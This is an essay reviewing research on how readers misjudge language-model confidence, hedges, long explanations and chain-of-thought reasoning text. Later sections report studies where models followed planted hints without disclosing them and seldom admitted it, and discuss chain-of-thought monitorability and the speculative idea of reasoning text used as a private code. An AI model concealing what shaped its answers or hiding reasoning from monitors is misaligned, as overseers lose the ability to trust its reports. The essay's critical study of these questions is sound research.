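Other studies disagree about how informative hedges are. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that hedging language predicted correctness better than either the model's stated percentages or its internal probabilities. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was biased and only weakly related to correctness. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since one expression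 of confidence can't describe a long answer in which some claims are solid and others are guesses. Ulmer and colleagues compared five commercial models and found that some used words of confidence and doubt perfectly in line with correctness, while others sounded surer when they were wrong.

The long-form study found that the most reliable signal was agreement between repeated answers, which readers can check by asking the same question in several new chats. Duan and colleagues describe a case where this would have helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" about the cause of a patient's stomach symptoms, but its answer wasn't among the four options. Five separate attempts at the same question produced three different answers. On another question, the model wrote that it was "not completely confident", but its answer was right and all five attempts agreed. Agreement isn't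 proof, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Model answers often contain no hedge at all. In a March 2025 test cited by Ulmer and colleagues, the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, so at least 59% of its responses were wrong and contained no hedge. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a reader who takes the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence is making the same kind of inference as one who relies on "very likely".

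### Across languages

The probability a GPT model assigns to a phrase can depend on the language, which a bilingual reader might not expect. Tang and colleagues tested the GPT models on their phrases in both English and Chinese, and the numbers for most phrases changed little. "Highly likely" moved by 10 points, but "we doubt" moved by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5.

The translation may explain that. A common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", so a sentence with it can suggest that something is probably true. Chinese-trained ERNIE-4 also differed from the English-language survey by 40 points on this phrase but was much closer on the rest. If the researchers used this verb, the models may have understood the Chinese correctly. Someone who relies on a model to translate a report would still get a very different forecast.

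*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) examines how much confidence native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi read into a model's answers. GPT-5 mini wrote answers in each language with different degrees of confidence. Native speakers read 80 answers in their own language and marked the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to express. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones.

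This difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Each group rated phrases in its own language, with only seven to ten raters per language, and native speakers hadn't checked all the phrases beforehand. The ratings would look the same whether Italian readers take weak hedges more strongly or GPT-5 mini writes them too strongly in Italian. Either way, a hedge meant to sound very doubtful sounds less doubtful to someone reading the model's Italian.

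Terranova and colleagues also checked how well confidence matched accuracy in 23 small and medium-sized open models. The models had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots. Calibration was best in English, and clearly better than in every other language except French. Language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for accuracy, so the models' greater knowledge in English doesn't fully explain the gap.

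The study also tested the common suggestion of having the model give a number to avoid misunderstandings. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and finally the percentages they stated. The models favoured multiples of five, as people do when they round. They sometimes expressed confidence below 25% on a question with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

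In a smaller test on open questions, which are closer to ordinary chat, hedges did better than internal probabilities but were still off by an average of 49 percentage points. According to Ballon, Kejriwal proposes that a model ask what a user means by a vague word or say how it interprets the word. This would clear up misunderstandings about definitions, but a model could still write "likely (about 80%)" and be right only 40% of the time.

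### A word with a private effect

People and models roughly agree on what "likely" means, but *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports an ordinary English word that had an unexpected effect on a model.

The researchers had added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted nothing in the model except the new word's list. Each training example paired a request for an answer described by the new word with a one-sentence reply. After training, the model gave one-sentence answers to requests that included the word.

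Then they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the invented word, and one was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the original model's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the one-sentence answers in the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the invented word, where the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

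Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They found others, though most had weaker effects. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer, for example, made it flatter the user somewhat more. The researchers discovered "lack" informally and relied on their own sense that the word has little to do with brevity. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. Both models come from Google, so the effect may not extend to other companies' models.

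An earlier position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), starts from the premise that people and models divide the world into different concepts, and proposes new words to bridge the gap. "Lack" fits that premise, but one odd word is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Still, someone who happened to include such a word in a question could be misled without noticing, because they would get a very short answer and might conclude, as they would with a person, that there wasn't much more to say.

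## Long, fluent explanations taken as signs of knowledge

A long, detailed answer suggests that its author knows the subject. Between people this is a reasonable guess, because someone who doesn't understand a physics problem will usually run out of things to say after a sentence or two, or start to hedge. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) notes that listeners use a speaker's confidence to decide how far to change their own minds, although people tend to overrate themselves in most subjects. But a language model can write a hundred fluent words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

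### What readers can tell from an explanation

The main evidence comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, who compared how well models and their readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their two main experiments had 301 participants, all in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. (The version of GPT-4o was the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

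For the exam questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as its next token and scaled them to add up to 1. If C had the highest probability, at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its model confidence was 0.46. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model confidence.

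They then told the model which answer it had given and asked for an explanation. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. This estimate is called human confidence. Participants never saw the model's own numbers.

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

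calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 40 answers, of which 60% are right, and 55% confident in each of another 60, of which 50% are right. The reader's calibration error is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

They measured discrimination with the AUC, which is the same as the AUROC in the previous section:

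AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

A reader might give 90%, 80% and 60% to three right answers and 85% and 50% to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher number in four of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.67.

Model confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Given one right answer and one wrong one, readers would favor the right one about six times in ten, compared with five for guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model's and readers' scores the discrimination gap.

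The calibration gap is the difference between readers' calibration error and the model's. On the exam questions, readers' error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models, mainly because readers expected too many answers to be right. On the trivia questions, the gap nearly vanished, with errors of 0.165 for readers and 0.141 for the model. But the discrimination gap was larger on the trivia than on the exam questions, so readers' confidence estimates can be almost as well calibrated as the model's and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

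Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The experiment used questions with an even spread of model confidence, so it included more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader with an accurate idea of its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got about half right in both sets. It also can't explain the discrimination gap, since readers and models judged the same answers.

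Knowing the subject didn't noticeably help either. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What length adds

In a second experiment, participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

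Readers trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long explanations more than short ones. The researchers had spread the lengths evenly across the questions, so an answer's length was almost no evidence of whether it was correct. The extra text could still have helped readers spot mistakes, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57), and the data favored no difference between the two by about four to one.

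Both AUCs are lower than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers also assigned wording such as "I am sure" without regard to the model's confidence, so readers could not use it to judge how confident the model was.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 experiment with about 400 people, the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how far it persuaded them. This is only a partial counterexample, because the chatbot's two kinds of answer differed by just 21 words on average, far less than the longest and shortest versions did in the Steyvers experiment, and being persuaded by an answer isn't the same as judging it correct.

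Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a language model's explanations sound more confident than its internal probabilities warrant. Raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so post-training reinforces them. Also, once the model has written an answer, it may continue with whatever text best supports that answer.

An example from the study's materials shows how readily a model writes an explanation to fit the position it is given. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. In a shorter version, it switched to a wrong answer. The "not sure" explanations could therefore contain worse arguments as well as hedges, which complicates the experiment. In a follow-up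 with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their original explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model.

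### Expecting a machine to be sure

Readers may also overestimate a model's confidence before reading its explanation. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched another person and an AI make choices, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The accuracy and speed of the two followed the same pattern, so only the label differed. People rated the AI as more confident both when the task was to find a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images (54 versus 46) and when it was to say which of two countries had the larger population (63 versus 59).

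There was no overall difference when participants named the emotion on a face. That fits the irony experiment described earlier, in which people more readily assumed an AI had missed the point. To test whether expectations were responsible, Colombatto and Fleming showed participants two algorithms, one of which was more accurate at first. The two later performed equally well, but participants still rated the one that had started better as more confident (59 versus 55).

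These AIs were robots or algorithms that made choices without writing anything, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a chatbot. Participants rated how sure the AI seemed, but a reader can think a chatbot sounds sure without believing it. In a separate experiment, though, people changed their answers more often on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

Participants also took quick answers as a sign of confidence. People do tend to slow down when they are unsure, but a chatbot's speed depends heavily on its hardware and on how much text it produces.

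### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If the model's internal probabilities are more informative than its explanations, an obvious remedy is to match the wording to those probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there to 0.75, and "sure" above that. An announcement by UC Irvine (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence during the experiment, but the researchers did the matching afterwards.

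| Model | Measure | Model confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

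Both gaps narrowed for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations. On the other hand, participants had been seeing hedges that meant nothing, and people who used a chatbot with reliable hedges might learn to take them more seriously.

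In the exam experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. Across both experiments, with ordinary and altered explanations combined, they got 51% of answers right with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, slightly below the models' own 52% and 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence didn't improve participants' answers.

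Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' lack of independent knowledge, and arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. A reader who knows nothing else and switches to one of the other three options at random will be right with probability (1 − *p*)/3, which is better than staying only if *p* is below 1/4. But the model picks the most probable of four options, and that option can't have a probability below 1/4. If the model's confidence is accurate, a reader with no other information should never switch, however doubtful the answer sounds. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to someone who can look it up, ask somebody else or put off the decision.

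Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, have since automated the remedy. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that number using a record of right and wrong answers, looks up hedges that convey the corrected number, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. In tests on five open models, it improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models did much of the judging of how confident the answers sounded, so it's less clear how well the rewritten answers would convey the right level of confidence to people.

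Even if a model's wording matches its confidence exactly, the wording is no better a guide to accuracy than the confidence is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that AUC, a measure of how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In the paper's simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers meant withholding 52% of its right answers. Hedges based on the same scores would also be attached to many right answers.

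### Hedges and disclaimers

Readers rely less on hedged answers. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on people who could look things up. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. In two of the groups, they added a hedge to a random half of the answers.

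| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The people without the AI did best. Of these, 93% said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who had the AI without hedges.

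The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people check more, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on questions the AI had got right and raised it by 8.4 points on those it had got wrong. At these rates, random hedges would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. The estimate is rough, but many of today's systems are well above that level on ordinary questions.

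Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 took the hedges to mean that the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Those who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid such hedges.

A disclaimer attached to every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", may teach a newcomer that the system makes mistakes, but it can't help anyone decide which answer to check. It appears on every right answer and every wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a model that hedges everything equally. A disclaimer that appears only on medical answers indicates only that the subject is medicine, which the reader already knew.

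Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research. Their randomly placed hedges prompted some useful checking, but they appeared on only half of the answers and in a single session. People may soon stop noticing a hedge that appears under every answer.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the Steyvers comparison with current models. The exact figures come from three models that are now several generations old. The calibration gap is the finding most likely to have changed, because readers who trust every answer will look better calibrated as models become more accurate, even if they are no better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

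Evidence is mixed on whether newer models' confidence predicts if they are right. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.79 after it had solved them, but 0.50, which is chance, beforehand. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested one very narrow task, the stated confidence of five out of six leading models gave no useful indication of whether they were right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), 18 models rated their confidence as high, medium or low. The ratings didn't predict correctness, and the models seldom chose "low". These studies used the models' stated confidence, which is often less accurate than the internal probabilities Steyvers and colleagues used.

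Experiments also suggest that explanations raise confidence more than they improve judgment. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people accepted more of an AI's answers when a language model wrote the supporting material than when they were given passages or whole documents from the source.

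Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closest to the original question. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Some participants saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against. (The figures for wrong answers below are worked out from the paper's accuracy rates.)

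| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures suggest that these explanations do help people a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, since the argument in favor raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. With 25 people in each group, however, differences of this size could be chance. Arguments on both sides were the only kind of explanation in the table that made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. A reader can get something similar from any chatbot by asking for the best case against what it has just said.

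## Reasoning text taken as an account of how the answer was reached

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. This text is full of phrases such as "Okay, let's see", "Hmm" and "Wait", so it reads like a transcript of someone thinking aloud. We normally take what a person says while thinking aloud as a report of how they reached their answer, and people, including many researchers, tend to read a model's reasoning text the same way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought (CoT), a common name for reasoning text, also treated it as a way to understand how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

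A text can be a good argument for an answer without showing where the answer came from. A student who guesses that the answer is 12 and then writes a correct proof has shown that the answer is right, but not how they arrived at it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. There is more reason to expect faithfulness from reasoning text than from an explanation written afterwards, because the model generates its answer from a text that already includes the reasoning. But the reasoning may influence the answer in ways that have little to do with what its sentences mean to a reader.

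### Which sentence mattered

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by the same group in which readers mostly couldn't tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text led to which. Readers should be able to tell this if the text reports how the model worked.

The experimenters collected reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for grade-school arithmetic problems. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again from the remaining text. The model always took the most probable token, so any change had to come from the deletion. A language model then rated how similar the two versions of the target were. An earlier sentence counted as crucial if deleting it changed the target substantially. Participants saw the target and four earlier sentences and had to pick the crucial one. As a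 hint, they also saw how the target would begin if the crucial sentence were deleted.

In one problem, a man called Kylar is buying 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that a pair costs $8 and that eight pairs cost $64. Then it wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Without the crucial sentence, it would have gone straight on to state the total. The four candidates were:

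- the opening words, "Okay, let's see."
- a statement of the two prices
- a remark that every other glass is cheaper
- the calculation that 60% of $5 is $3

Most participants chose the calculation. The crucial sentence was "Okay, let's see."

Eighty people answered 50 questions like this one. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who already knew about reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

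The participants evidently shared an idea of which sentences mattered. On half of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen by chance. The sentence they favored was crucial in only about 40% of those cases. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing, so their shared idea evidently tended to mislead them on Qwen-3's text.

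It is less clear that the participants misunderstood the reasoning. The $64 does depend on the second glass costing $3, so a participant who chose that calculation had understood the arithmetic. Deleting it changed little, probably because the next sentence repeats the $3. Deleting "Okay, let's see" removed a pause for checking, but nothing in the example suggests that this would have changed the total. The test compared single sentences rather than final answers, so a deletion that only changed the order of the steps could count as much as one that made the answer wrong. And because the model always took the most probable token, a tiny change in probabilities could replace the whole sentence when "Wait" and "Therefore" were almost equally likely.

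The problems were also easy, which let participants concentrate on the connections between sentences. But a model that can do such arithmetic with little or no written working may not rely much on any particular sentence, so the result may not carry over to harder problems. The test also didn't include transcripts of people thinking aloud, where phrases like "okay, let's see" might affect what comes next just as unpredictably. The experiment is good evidence that readers can't tell what makes a model write its next sentence, but weaker evidence that they can't follow its argument for the answer.

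### Stored results instead of a story

Levy and colleagues propose treating the reasoning text as state, the stored information a computation needs to continue. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who is solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person will need next, but it needn't record the thinking behind each word. The person might also use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

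A language model is in a similar position, because it adds one token at a time and then starts again from the longer text. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. (Real systems save some intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, but the model could recompute these from the text.)

The Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems, show how state differs from a narrative. The sequence starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and a program can get the next number by pairing the list with its own reverse:

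1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42" doesn't show the multiplications. Another standard formula computes each number from the previous one alone (14 × 18/6 = 42) and produces the same list. Someone who sees only the list can't tell which method produced it.

The stored numbers may not mean what they seem to. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still report 42. They suggest that a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a code for something else.

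That last step is speculative. The add-ten program is invented, and the paper gives no case of a model using that phrase as a code. It does cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning text and still got accurate answers. These show that the text doesn't have to make sense, but not that today's models ignore its meaning. Models learn from human writing, where "5" means five, so the ordinary meaning is probably the easiest code for them to use. Text that serves as state can also be a record of how the answer was reached. Someone doing long multiplication on paper writes down partial results because they need them, and a teacher can still see the method from the page.

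### What the text leaves out

An account can also mislead by omission. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with added hints that all pointed to wrong answers. One question asked what GDP stands for and ended with a tag that marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When Mehta asked them afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. He concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

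Neither figure supports that very well. The 20.7% counts every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and explained the term correctly without mentioning the tag, which an honest account of its answer arguably didn't need to include. The 99.4% is weak evidence because the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so the model could have found it then. Models also answer yes too readily, and they reported a hint in 68% of 220 trials when Mehta told them to check for hints in questions that had none.

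Leaving out the trials where Mehta had told the models to look for hints, a model followed the hint without mentioning it in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%. When asked, the model admitted following the hint in only 65 of these. Some of the 382 were probably ordinary mistakes. Across the main experiment, the models gave 1,075 wrong answers that no hint had suggested, and these were spread over two options per question. If the hinted option was about as tempting as either of those, the models would have picked it roughly 540 times without any hint.

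Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* avoided the first problem by counting only the cases in which a model had used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old now, but the figures show how little a reader can conclude when a model doesn't mention a hint. Suppose that a model never mentions a hint it didn't use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention 75% of the hints it did use, so the lack of a mention has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, about 1.33, as evidence that the hint had no influence. That would raise the probability of no influence from 50% to 57%, or to 62% for DeepSeek-R1.

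Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user who has seen the model point out a bad suggestion might reasonably, but usually wrongly, expect it to credit a good one.

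Asking models to be more open about their reasoning has had mixed results. Mehta found that telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference to how often they mentioned hints, which they did in 21.8% of trials. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% in a follow-up. But in a separate comparison, the same instruction was associated with a fall in accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of trials in which models followed the misleading hints rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Drawing a model's attention to a hint seems to make the hint more influential. The questions weren't matched between the conditions, so the true effects may be smaller.

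### How readers handle flawed reasoning

Readers have trouble spotting omissions even when they are looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's step-by-step judgment of whether the behavior in it was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations sound and planted one kind of error in the rest. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

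| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who noticed the error in a flawed explanation rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated it at 3.12, nearly as high as for sound explanations. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited explanations of six other models. Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, as it often is between people, so the 39.4% may understate how many noticed the gap.

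Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people less critical without making them more trusting. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations and seem to include the sound ones, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for missing steps.

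Most of these studies show people the full reasoning text, which ordinary users seldom see. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead. Their experiment with difficult exam problems, described in the previous section, included both versions. People who saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning text accepted more of its right answers (75%) than people who saw only the answer, and about as many of its wrong ones (54%). People who saw a summary accepted 66% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. They say that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures show a clear increase only for correct answers, and even that is uncertain because the groups were so small. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites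 a less encouraging result, in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognize correct answers but also made incorrect ones persuasive.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning texts and 83% of the one-sided arguments for the answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had finished, and it had no record of its own of how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer. Participants evidently felt they understood the process because the arguments were clear.

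In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated reasoning about which events had happened at the same time, with each person seeing only one kind of text. Those who read DeepSeek-R1's original text rated how well they understood the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for those who read summaries of it. Ratings of mental demand were also much higher for the original text (4.65 against 2.87). Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on the different kinds of text, the original text gave the best accuracy in three of them. This fits the idea that reasoning text works as state, since wording that is useful to a model can be hard for a person to read. The ratings show that people found the summaries easy to follow, but not that the summaries were accurate.

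Even experienced users can struggle to follow reasoning text. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine frequent users of reasoning models to find the errors in a sample of it. The participants complained about its length, and several said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the text kept correcting itself. The researchers then built a tool that diagrams these connections and flags doubtful steps. It checks facts by web search and logic with a separate program. In interviews, 16 people found the tool more helpful than the plain text. The diagram shows which statements support which others, but it doesn't show which ones influenced the model.

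### Where the text is useful

A reader can check whether each step in a solution is correct without knowing how the model found it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this by asking 50 people to look for errors in solutions written by GPT-5, some of which had a single planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they located the error 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions, although slightly more people named that format as their favorite.

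The first figure probably rests on very few answers, since 95.5% is 21 out of 22. The problems were also short, about four steps each, and the errors were definite mistakes in calculation or premises. Still, the same participants checked the plain text well even though they agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. The poor results in the sentence-deletion test therefore don't make reasoning text useless for checking.

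Reasoning text may also reveal what a model is doing on problems too hard to solve without written working. The person at the whiteboard can't finish a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) examined whether such results are readable. They took difficult problems that five models had solved correctly and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the text for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Average legibility was between 97% and 99.9%, and average coverage was between 95% and 99.4%. We would expect lower scores if models often used private codes like the add-ten program.

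These scores needn't conflict with the low ratings that people gave DeepSeek-R1's text, because the two measure different things. Gemini doesn't get tired as human readers do, and Emmons and colleagues deliberately didn't penalize long-windedness or false starts. A text can contain every necessary step and still be exhausting to read. The scores also don't measure faithfulness, and the team warns that on easy problems the text may be a justification unrelated to the real computation. Future training methods or designs could make reasoning text less readable, which is one reason the team wants developers to keep measuring readability.

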